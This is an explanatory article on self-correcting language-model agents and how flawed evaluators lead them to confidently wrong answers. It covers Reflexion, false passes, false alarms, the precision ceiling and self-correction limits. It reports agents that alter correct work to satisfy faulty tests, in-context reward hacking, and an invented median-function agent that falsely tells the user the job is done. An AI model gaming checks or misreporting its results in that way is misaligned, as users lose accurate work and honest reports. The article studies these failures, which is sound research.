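# How a weak or wrong evaluator drives a self-correcting agent toward confidently wrong answers

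## How a self-correcting agent works and what its evaluator does

A self-correcting agent is a language-model program that attempts a task, checks the attempt, and tries again using the result of the check. Developers use this design for writing software, answering questions and operating computers, because a first attempt often contains a mistake that a second could fix. The part that checks the attempt is called the evaluator. Its verdict determines whether the agent tries again and often shapes what the agent changes, so a faulty evaluator can cause mistakes as well as miss them.

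Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that returns the median of a list, and specifies that a list of even length should give the average of the two middle numbers. The agent writes a correct function, which returns 2.5 for 1, 2, 3 and 4. But the agent has also written a test that wrongly expects 2, the lower of the two middle numbers. When the function fails this test, the agent writes itself a note to stop averaging and changes the function. The new version passes, and the agent tells the user that the job is done, even though the function no longer does what the user specified.

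This case is invented, but *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sequence to motivate its work on when an agent should stop revising. In that sequence, a checker wrongly rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the checker then accepts the broken version.

### The Reflexion loop

The best-known version of the design is Reflexion, which Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe as a loop over four parts. One trial goes like this:

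1. The **actor**, a language model, receives the task and whatever is in memory. It returns an attempt, which may be an answer, a program, or a series of actions together with the environment's responses.
2. The **evaluator** receives the attempt and returns a score. In most of the experiments the score is just pass or fail.
3. The **reflection** model, also a language model, receives the attempt, the score and the existing memory. It returns a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do differently.
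4. The agent appends those sentences to **memory**, which usually holds between one and three reflections. The actor then starts the task afresh with the updated memory in its prompt.

Shinn and colleagues define the agent's policy as the actor plus its memory. Only the memory changes from one trial to the next, while the weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) stay the same. Everything the agent has learned from its trials is in a paragraph or so of text that it wrote itself.

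In one run in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up a mug, goes to the wrong desk, tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there, and fails. The reflection notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and proposes finding the lamp first. On the second trial, the agent goes to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp, and succeeds. The evaluator's verdict provides only one bit, "fail", and the reflection model works out what went wrong and what to try next. That's impressive when the attempt really did fail. When it didn't, the reflection model must still explain a failure, and the explanation it invents can stay in memory as a false lesson.

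According to the paper's text, the loop runs until the evaluator judges an attempt correct. In the pseudocode, it continues while the evaluator has not passed the attempt "or" trials remain. Taken literally, this means continuing after a pass until the trials run out, so the "or" should presumably be an "and". In practice, the loop ends when an attempt passes or the trial budget runs out. In the question-answering runs, the agent gave up on a question after three failures in a row.

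With this setup the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks and improved by 20 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several Wikipedia articles. The coding results, where the agent wrote its own tests, were more mixed. The HotpotQA gain comes with a caveat, because the evaluator there compared each answer with the answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, point out that using the key this way stops the loop as soon as the answer is right, so the agent can't change a right answer to a wrong one. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call such experiments unrealistic, because anyone who already has the answers has little need for the agent.

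*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler design, in which one model does everything. The model writes a draft, criticizes it, and uses the criticism to revise it, for at most four rounds. The prompt includes all the earlier drafts and criticisms. The criticism also signals when to stop, so there is no separate verdict. This worked well for tasks like making code more readable. On grade-school mathematics it gained 0.2 percentage points or less, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Huang and colleagues use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for this kind of setup, in which the model judges its own work with no outside evidence.

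The loop has since moved into commercial products. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documents a feature in which the user writes a rubric, a separate grader scores the agent's work against it, and the agent receives the list of criteria it failed. The grader has its own context window so the agent's reasoning can't sway it. Nowicki and Bhat (2026) give a worked example in *Outcomes* in which the agent writes a research brief and the grader opens every cited link to check the quotations. Their reason for using a grader is that agents are good at producing "things that look done".

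### What each kind of evaluator can detect

An **answer key** shows only whether the final answer matches, not how the agent reached it. The result also depends on the matching method. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for HotpotQA, which would reject "one half" when the key has "0.5", but uses a program that recognizes equivalent expressions for mathematics. Where no key exists, recomputation can sometimes replace it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a business agent whose output is recalculated by LibreOffice, an office program. This catches a wrong sum but not a correct sum of the wrong column.

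**Tests that other people supply** run the program on chosen inputs and compare results. They carry some of the developers' intent, which is their great advantage, but they are blind to behavior that nobody thought to test, and they can be too picky. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that asks models to fix reported problems in real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions. (That sample leans toward trouble by design, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower.)

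**Tests that the agent writes** need no outside help, but they can only be as good as the agent's understanding of the task. Shinn and colleagues had the agent discard tests that weren't valid code and keep at most six. That filter would not have caught the faulty median test, which is valid code. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) measures how far such tests can be trusted. Coding agents built on six recent frontier models wrote test suites from a specification alone. On average, a correct reference program passed 88% of the tests, so roughly one test in eight would reject correct work. The larger problem was that the suites missed faults. The best agent's suites caught only 55% of deliberately planted faults, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. The agents were much better at writing programs than at testing them, as the programs they wrote from the same specifications passed up to 93% of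 the reference tests.

A **hand-written rule** detects the failures its author anticipated. In ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues had the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The rule takes little compute and caught most of the agent's real trouble, but it checks only for repetition and length, so it would also interrupt an agent making steady progress on a long chore.

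A **language-model judge** can read anything and apply criteria that nobody could write as code, such as whether an argument is persuasive. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, warn that vague criteria or a biased judge may reward superficial compliance. A judge also misses errors in reasoning it can't follow. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as checkers of difficult mathematical proofs. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models it examined closely, could not identify errors in the work of stronger models.

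A **vote** draws several answers from the model and takes the most common one. It detects only agreement, which carries some information about whether an answer is correct. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a study of models that translate questions into database queries, agreement among samples scored 0.618 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every right query ranks above every wrong one. A strong model acting as judge scored 0.712 on the same queries, which is better but still not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

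### Four outcomes and four defects

Any accept-or-reject check has four possible outcomes:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt is right** | Correct pass: the agent stops with a right answer | False alarm: the agent revises a right answer |
| **Attempt is wrong** | False pass: the agent stops with a wrong answer | Detected error: the agent gets a chance to repair it |

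Wu and colleagues assign a probability to each kind of error. The evaluator accepts a wrong attempt with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁. Its ability to tell right attempts from wrong ones is J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. An oracle, an evaluator that is always right, has J = 1. At J = 0, the evaluator accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

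An evaluator that catches most wrong solutions can still pass almost as many wrong ones as right ones. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, then compared the agent's own check with the official grader's result. The agents checked their work in 99.53% of those runs. They passed 90.25% of the right solutions and caught 61.43% of the wrong ones, but only 51.52% of the solutions they passed were right.

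Those averages are consistent with about 31 of every 100 first solutions being right. The check passed about 28 of those 31, and about 27 of the 69 wrong ones. A solution that passed was therefore about as likely to be wrong as right, even though the check rejected most of the wrong solutions, because so many first solutions were wrong. A rejection was correct 92.65% of the time.

The defects that matter for the loop don't correspond exactly to those in the table. When the evaluator passes wrong work, the loop ends, so the agent never reflects on the work or learns that it was wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written checkers, had to drop 35 tasks because the program reading the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

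An evaluator that rejects correct work keeps the loop going when it should have ended. One checker in *VerifierBench* rejected a legal database query because the checker's list of permitted queries was incomplete. More effort on the checker doesn't always help. In *Veritas* (2026), a system for writing such checkers, giving the model extra evidence and domain rules without guidance on how to write checks made the results worse on one benchmark, because the model added checks that correct solutions failed.

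A verdict can also be correct but uninformative. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), an oracle flagged wrong answers but never showed where the errors were. With the better of two correction methods, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 9% to 25% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. A majority vote over ten samples reached 21% with no oracle, so perfect verdicts on whether an answer was wrong helped surprisingly little.

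Finally, the evaluator can *enforce a wrong target*, a standard that only wrong attempts can meet. The median test, for example, produces a false alarm on the first trial and a false pass on the second. These look like separate errors in the table, but they have the same cause. A noisy judge that misreads a right answer may accept it on another reading, but the median test will reject the right function every time. An agent is therefore more likely to end up wrong the more faithfully it follows the test's verdict.

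### Proxies, reward hacking and being confidently wrong

A *proxy* is a measurable signal that stands in for what someone wants. Every evaluator except an oracle is a proxy. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) builds an especially clear example from multiple-choice exam questions. Some questions come with a hint, and on those the proxy reward goes to the answer the hint suggests. The true reward always goes to the correct answer. Subtracting one reward from the other measures the gap between them, which is rarely possible in real tasks.

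*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy without achieving, or while harming, what the proxy stands for. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a related formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a true reward and its proxy are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that the proxy scores A strictly above B while the true reward scores A strictly below B. The faulty median test meets this definition because it scores a policy that returns 2 above one that returns 2.5, while the true reward ranks them the other way. Hackability is a property of the two rewards, so a pair can be hackable even if no agent has exploited it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimization systematically pushes a model toward outputs that score well but are worse, which would exclude a single lucky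 pass. Neither definition requires an intent to cheat, and the median agent was trying to help.

Reward hacking can also happen without training. It is called *in-context reward hacking* when the cause is text fed back to the model and the weights don't change. The proxy may even be the user's own request. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the prompt as an incomplete statement of what the user wants, so an agent can satisfy every word of it and still deliver the wrong thing.

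An answer is "confidently wrong" here if it is wrong and the agent stops because its check passed, reports success, or assigns the answer a high probability. An agent can do one of these without the others. Reflexion contains no probabilities, so a passed check is the only sign of confidence. When a model does state a probability, the relevant measure is *calibration*, the match between its confidence and the share of its answers that are right. In the database-query study, the model's stated confidence was badly miscalibrated after a round of self-correction. The median agent was confidently wrong in two ways, because it stopped on a pass and reported success. If it had run out of trials and returned its last attempt with a failing test and a warning, it might have been just as wrong, but the user would have known to check the answer.

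## When the evaluator passes a wrong answer

A false pass ends the Reflexion loop, so the agent returns a wrong answer as final. Being good at diagnosing mistakes doesn't help the model, because it only diagnoses attempts the evaluator marked as failed.

Newer coding agents don't necessarily stop when tests pass, because the model itself decides when to submit. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified and scored the intermediate patches with hidden tests. Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its tests first passed. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of the runs in one agent framework (mini-SWE-agent) and 66% in another (SWE-agent), but most were further tests and cleanup. In 80–87% of these mini-SWE-agent runs, the model submitted the same patch it had when the tests first passed.

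How much the extra work helps depends on the agent. The model changed its patch after a pass much more often in SWE-agent than in mini-SWE-agent. Stopping it early would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points in SWE-agent and 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more patches than they repaired. So an agent that keeps working after a false pass sometimes corrects its answer, but it has no evidence that it needs to.

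A false pass can fully convince an agent that its answer is right. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which the model Kimi K3 had to simulate a material that hardens as it deforms. The model misread one material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. Its tests passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), an agent saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the code it had inherited behaved the same way. It then stopped with more than three hours left, so a longer time limit might not have helped.

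The damage grows when later work builds on the wrong answer. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents built software features in successive stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Nobody told the agents whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. Agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after a stage that had passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Part of the gap presumably exists because a feature that is hard at one stage is also hard at the next. But Wang and colleagues also traced the causes, and found defects inherited from earlier stages in 72.9% of the later stages that failed.

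### Reflexion's coding results

The original Reflexion experiments showed early signs of this problem. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-4 on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and had the agent judge its programs with tests it wrote itself. GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of the problems in each set. With Reflexion, accuracy rose to 91% on HumanEval but fell to 77% on MBPP.

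Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

These percentages are shares of the programs that *passed* the tests. The share of wrong programs that passed can be much higher. If the published rates describe first attempts, the 80% baseline implies that the agent's tests passed roughly two-thirds of the wrong MBPP programs, but only about one in twenty of the wrong HumanEval programs. On that assumption, the MBPP tests were poor at catching errors, and the 16.3% figure is low only because most of the programs were right to begin with.

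False passes alone can't explain a drop below the baseline. If the tests accept a wrong first program, the agent submits a program that would have been wrong without Reflexion too. For accuracy to fall, the agent has to turn right programs into wrong ones, which it can do only after the tests fail a right program. In the published table, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests were right, compared with 40% on HumanEval. The most likely explanation for the MBPP drop is that the agent revised right programs that had failed its tests, and the tests then passed some of the broken versions, though some of the three-point drop could also be chance variation between runs. Results on MBPP problems translated into Rust support the view that false passes alone don't lower accuracy, since about 16% of the passing programs there were wrong as well, yet accuracy rose from 71% to 75%.

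Shinn and colleagues nonetheless preferred false alarms to false passes, because after a false alarm the agent can still reflect, and may work out that the test is wrong and leave the program alone. After a false pass, the agent submits a wrong program with no chance to reconsider. They are right that, in principle, the agent can recover only from the false alarm. To do so, however, it has to recognize that the test is wrong and not the code, and the MBPP result suggests that GPT-4 didn't always manage this.

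### What ten terminal agents missed

HumanEval problems are only a few lines long and models have improved a lot since 2023, so it's reasonable to ask whether agents still accept their own incorrect work. The most direct evidence is Luo and colleagues' September 2026 diagnosis of ten terminal agents.

Luo and colleagues gave each agent the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times. Three language models then read the record of each run and marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, and whether the agent's first round of checks on that solution exposed an error. The researchers replayed the commands in a fresh environment up to the marked point and ran the official grader on the result. This showed whether the solution was correct when the agent was judging it, which the final score can't show. The replay worked in 98% of cases. The labels are less reliable. On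 20 runs that people had checked by hand, the three models got all the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time.

As the previous section reported, only about half of the solutions the agents passed were right. When the agents caught an error, they repaired it 49.36% of the time.

Even so, the work agents did after their first complete solution raised average accuracy from 32% to 57% by the end of the run, a gain of 25.4 points. Each of the ten agents gained at least 14 points. An agent that skipped its checks because they are unreliable would have done much worse.

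The gain also gives a rough idea of how often agents correct a wrong solution after it passes the checks. By a calculation from each agent's published figures, repairs of errors caught in the first round of checks account for about 18 or 19 of the 25 points. Almost all of the rest must have come from wrong solutions that passed the first round but were fixed later. About 25 in every 100 first solutions were wrong and passed, so the agents seem to have corrected at least a quarter of them. That is a good deal better than Reflexion, which by design never corrects a wrong solution that passes, but most false passes still went uncorrected.

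### The precision ceiling

Suppose an agent tries a task up to N times and submits the first attempt that passes its check. If the check can pass wrong answers, the agent may still fail however large N is, and a short calculation gives the limit on its chance of success.

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the check accepts a right attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. (In the notation of the previous section, f is ρ₀ and t is 1 − ρ₁.) The chance that an attempt is right and also passes is

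a = tp.

The chance that an attempt passes at all, right or wrong, is

s = a + f(1 − p).

For the agent to succeed on attempt number k, the first k − 1 attempts must all fail the check, and then attempt k must be right and pass. The chance of that is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up from k = 1 to k = N gives

chance of success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor in the right-hand brackets is the chance that some answer passes within N attempts, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of passing answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. The chance of success can therefore never exceed a/s, however long the agent keeps trying. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this limit the precision ceiling and proves the same formula for a system that collects all its accepted attempts and submits one at random.

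A check with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10 sounds rather good. On a moderately hard task, where p = 0.3, a is 0.285 and s is 0.355, so the ceiling is about 80%. On a very hard task, where p = 0.02, a is 0.019 and s is 0.117, so the ceiling is about 16%. The table shows the agent's results as its budget grows.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
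| p = 0.3 | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| p = 0.3 | 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| p = 0.3 | 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| p = 0.3 | no limit | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |
| p = 0.02 | 1 | 1.9% | 9.8% | 88.3% |
| p = 0.02 | 5 | 7.5% | 38.8% | 53.7% |
| p = 0.02 | 10 | 11.6% | 59.6% | 28.8% |
| p = 0.02 | no limit | 16.2% | 83.8% | 0% |

On the very hard task, then, an agent that retries until it passes the check will usually return a wrong answer. With a single attempt, it would most likely have failed the check, and the user would have known there was no answer. Extra attempts mostly turn those visible failures into false passes. They also raise the rate of right answers from 2% to 16%, so someone who counted only right answers would conclude that retrying helps.

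Dividing through by a puts the ceiling in a more revealing form:

a/s = 1 / (1 + (f/t) × (1 − p)/p).

The share of passed answers that are wrong depends on the ratio of f to t and the odds that an attempt is wrong. On the hard task, making the check accept *every* right attempt would only raise the ceiling from 16% to 17%. For a pass to be more likely right than wrong there, the check would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong attempts. Few of the evaluators described so far come close to that, and using several model judges instead of one doesn't reliably achieve it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for a check that never rejects right answers, and proves that the share of wrong answers among passes always rises as the model's ability falls.

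The formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent draws with the same p, which fits an agent that just samples again. A reflecting agent reads its earlier failures, so its p can change from trial to trial. A good reflection raises p, which raises the ceiling. But a reflection can also steer the agent toward whatever the check accepts, which raises f and lowers the ceiling. The calculation is therefore best used as a baseline for judging whether reflection helps.

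Real systems flatten out this way. Iyengar examined 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. At least one answer was right for 98% of the problems, but accuracy levelled off near 43% when a majority vote decided which answer to submit.

### When another attempt is a bad bet

The ceiling matters most for the popular plan of letting a cheap, weak model retry until its programs pass the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this plan on HumanEval and MBPP in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Each benchmark has an original set of tests and a much larger extended set. The researchers used the original tests as the agent's check and the extended tests to judge whether a program was correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

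Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of retries. In one false pass, a model was asked to return only the positive numbers in a list. Its program also dropped everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

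The ceilings come mostly from a subset of problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. An average false-pass rate hides this variation between problems. On a single task, the tests may be close to perfect or nearly worthless, and the agent usually can't tell which.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized errors. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost some number of points, and an agent with no passing program got 0. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the scoring ignored the computation used. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero, meaning that the model should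 not attempt the problem.

The tenth attempt is worse than the first, even though each is a fresh draw from the same model, because the agent only makes a tenth attempt on problems where the first nine failed, and those are mostly hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues show this in a simple mathematical model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones.

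With those values, about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong. After one failure, the chance that the problem is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and 42% of the programs that pass on the second attempt are wrong. Of those that pass on the third, 58% are wrong. If a wrong program loses one point and a right one gains one, the agent should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to lose a point than to gain one. A pass on the first attempt is therefore much better evidence that the program is right than a pass after several failures, although an agent will typically report both in the same words.

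There are limits to how far these results generalize. The problems were short, people had written the tests, and the analysis assumed that the tests never reject correct programs. The best number of attempts also varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama models, the share of wrong passes rose slowly with the number of attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues could not explain. When errors did little harm, it was therefore worth making many more attempts with these models. The basic argument, however, requires only a check that sometimes passes wrong work and a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

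### Do better models fool the check more often?

A better model may not remedy false passes, despite the evidence so far. Two years later, Iyengar reanalyzed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found that fixed tests pass wrong work more often as models improve. On HumanEval, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by this rate (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order). The results for ten models on MBPP were similar. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier work, which is confusing if you remember the earlier work as showing that weaker models have the problem.

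Both findings are correct, because they concern different rates:

- The rate that falls as models improve is the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. It is 1 minus the precision ceiling, and it tells a user how far to trust a pass.
- The rate that rises is the share of *wrong* programs that pass. It is f in the formula, and it describes how well the check catches this particular model's mistakes.

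The share of wrong programs that pass, f, can rise while the share of passing programs that are wrong falls. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, that the tests accept every right program, and that f is at the low end of the HumanEval range for the weak model and the high end for the strong one. Out of 1,000 programs, the weak model writes 900 wrong ones, of which about 14 pass alongside 100 right ones, so 12% of its passes are wrong. The strong model writes only 100 wrong programs, of which 31 pass alongside 900 right ones, so 3% of its passes are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs are twenty times as likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its passes are still more trustworthy.

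The terminal agents behaved the same way. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 caught 49.6% of its own wrong first solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 69.8%. Yet 64% of the solutions that GPT-5.5 passed were right, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B. Per 100 first solutions, each agent passed about 26 wrong ones, but GPT-5.5 also passed about 45 right ones and Qwen3.5-9B about 11. Each agent checked its own work, so GPT-5.5 was presumably the better checker as well as the better problem-solver, yet it missed a larger share of its errors.

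A natural explanation is that strong models make subtler mistakes. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, which any test will catch, whereas a strong model's may fail only on unusual inputs that nobody thought to test. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a matching pattern with language-model judges in place of tests. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When a stronger model wrote the answers, the judges rejected far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones.

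When a judge gives a score, adjusting the passing score for each model partly fixes the problem. Iyengar compared two Llama models on mathematics problems using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. With a fixed passing score, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's under 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared after he reset the passing score for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed. Ordinary tests have no passing score to adjust, so developers have to write better tests to catch the stronger model's errors.

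Iyengar therefore advises measuring a check's error rates again whenever the model changes. Suppose a task stays hard enough that the old and new models are each right only 2% of the time, and t is still 0.95. The precision ceiling on that task is 56% if f is 1.5%, but 6% if f is 31%. A developer who upgrades the model and keeps the old tests will probably see better results overall, even though a pass on the hardest tasks may have become almost worthless.

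## When the evaluator rejects a right answer or gives no reliable verdict

Passing a wrong answer leaves it unchanged, but rejecting a right answer can do more damage because the agent then tries to change it. If the reflection model invents a fault to explain the rejection, the actor may make the answer wrong while trying to fix that fault.

An instruction to revise can have the same effect without any evaluator. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When asked where you can find a snake in tall grass, the model correctly chose "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it pointed out that snakes also live in forests, and when then told to improve its answer, it switched to "tropical forest". When asked instead whether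 "field" was the most appropriate answer, the model kept it.

### An agent with no verdict

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion with one part missing. They ran GPT-4 on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| Setup | Right programs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Reflection but no tests | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| Tests but no reflection | 30 of 50 | 60% |
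| Tests and reflection | 34 of 50 | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program was right, so it revised in every round instead of stopping early and made what Shinn and colleagues call "harmful edits". Four programs out of 50 could easily be chance, so this result illustrates the problem but doesn't prove it.

An agent that must revise after every attempt behaves as if its evaluator rejected everything. This produces no false passes but a false alarm on every right answer. In the notation of the first section, ρ₀ is 0 and ρ₁ is 1, so J is 0 and the verdicts carry no information.

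The tests in the full setup weren't good either, as 37% of the programs that failed them were right. If the published rates describe first attempts, the tests rejected about 10 of the 30 right programs and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. The agent still gained, presumably because it didn't revise the 20 right programs that passed, and the tests caught 17 that were wrong.

### How accuracy changes over repeated revisions

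Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula for the balance between fixing and breaking. It needs two rates:

- CL, the "confidence level", is the share of right answers that are still right after a revision. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with how confident the model says it is.)
- CS, the "critique score", is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right.

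Let Acc_(t−1) be the share of answers that are right before round t. The right answers after the round are the ones that stayed right plus the ones that the revision fixed:

Acc_t = CL × Acc_(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc_(t−1)).

Accuracy stops changing when it is the same before and after a round. Calling that level L gives L = CL × L + CS × (1 − L), and therefore

L = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Subtracting L from both sides of the first formula shows how fast accuracy gets there:

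Acc_t − L = (CL − CS) × (Acc_(t−1) − L).

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and L by CL − CS, which is normally between 0 and 1, so accuracy approaches L wherever it started. At L, revision breaks as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones.

Accuracy rises to L if it starts lower and falls to L if it starts higher, so Yang and colleagues' term for L, "upper bound", is misleading. They set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to levels from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. When they prompted the same model with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell towards L.

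A strong model's accuracy can fall when it tries to correct itself. *Confidence v.s. Critique*, an earlier paper by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), measured both rates on GSM8K by asking each model the question again. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept 91.7% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. By the formula, it would level off at about 84%. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers, 96.8%, but fixed only 23.9% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy started at 93.6%, above its L of about 88%, and fell to 92.1% after one round.

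GPT-4 Turbo had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that, from a starting accuracy p, self-correction raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers fixed exceeds p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers broken. The multiplier is 3 when p is 75% and 19 when p is 95%. An agent that starts at 95% and breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every mistake.

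### Two agents that start at 80%

CL and CS combine the evaluator's errors with the actor's skill at revising. The following way of separating them is a simplified illustration, not part of Yang and colleagues' theory. Suppose the agent revises an answer only when the evaluator rejects it. It then loses a right answer only if the evaluator raises a false alarm and the revision breaks the answer. It fixes a wrong answer only if the evaluator detects the error and the revision repairs it. So

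CL = 1 − (false-alarm rate × chance that a revision breaks a right answer),

CS = detection rate × repair rate.

The table compares two invented agents whose first answers are right 80% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a revision breaks a right answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Repair rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| CL | 0.95 | 0.80 |
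| CS | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy after 1 round | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy after 3 rounds | 84.1% | 50.9% |
| Accuracy after 10 rounds | 85.6% | 38.4% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 37.5% |

Agent A gains almost 6 points and agent B loses more than half of its right answers, even though both evaluators catch 60% of wrong answers. A developer who measured only detection would rate the two evaluators equal. Agent A's false-alarm, detection and repair rates are close to the averages for the terminal agents in the previous section, but its chance of breaking a right answer is a guess.

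Either difference alone would turn A's gain into a loss. Raising only A's false-alarm rate to 0.4 would lower its limit to 60%, and lowering only its repair rate to 0.2 would lower the limit to about 71%. But if agent B had started at 30%, even its poor revisions would have helped.

### The 2023 case against self-correction

In 2023, many researchers believed that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it, partly because of results like Reflexion's. Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for at most two rounds. In one version, the process stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer without the key.

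| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

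Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key and fell in every row without it. The gains aren't evidence of self-correction, because the key kept every right answer from being revised. CL is therefore 1, and the formula's limit is 100% for any CS above zero.

The answer key reveals even more on multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a program that guessed at random among the options it hadn't tried, and was told when to stop, would fix half of its wrong answers within two rounds, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

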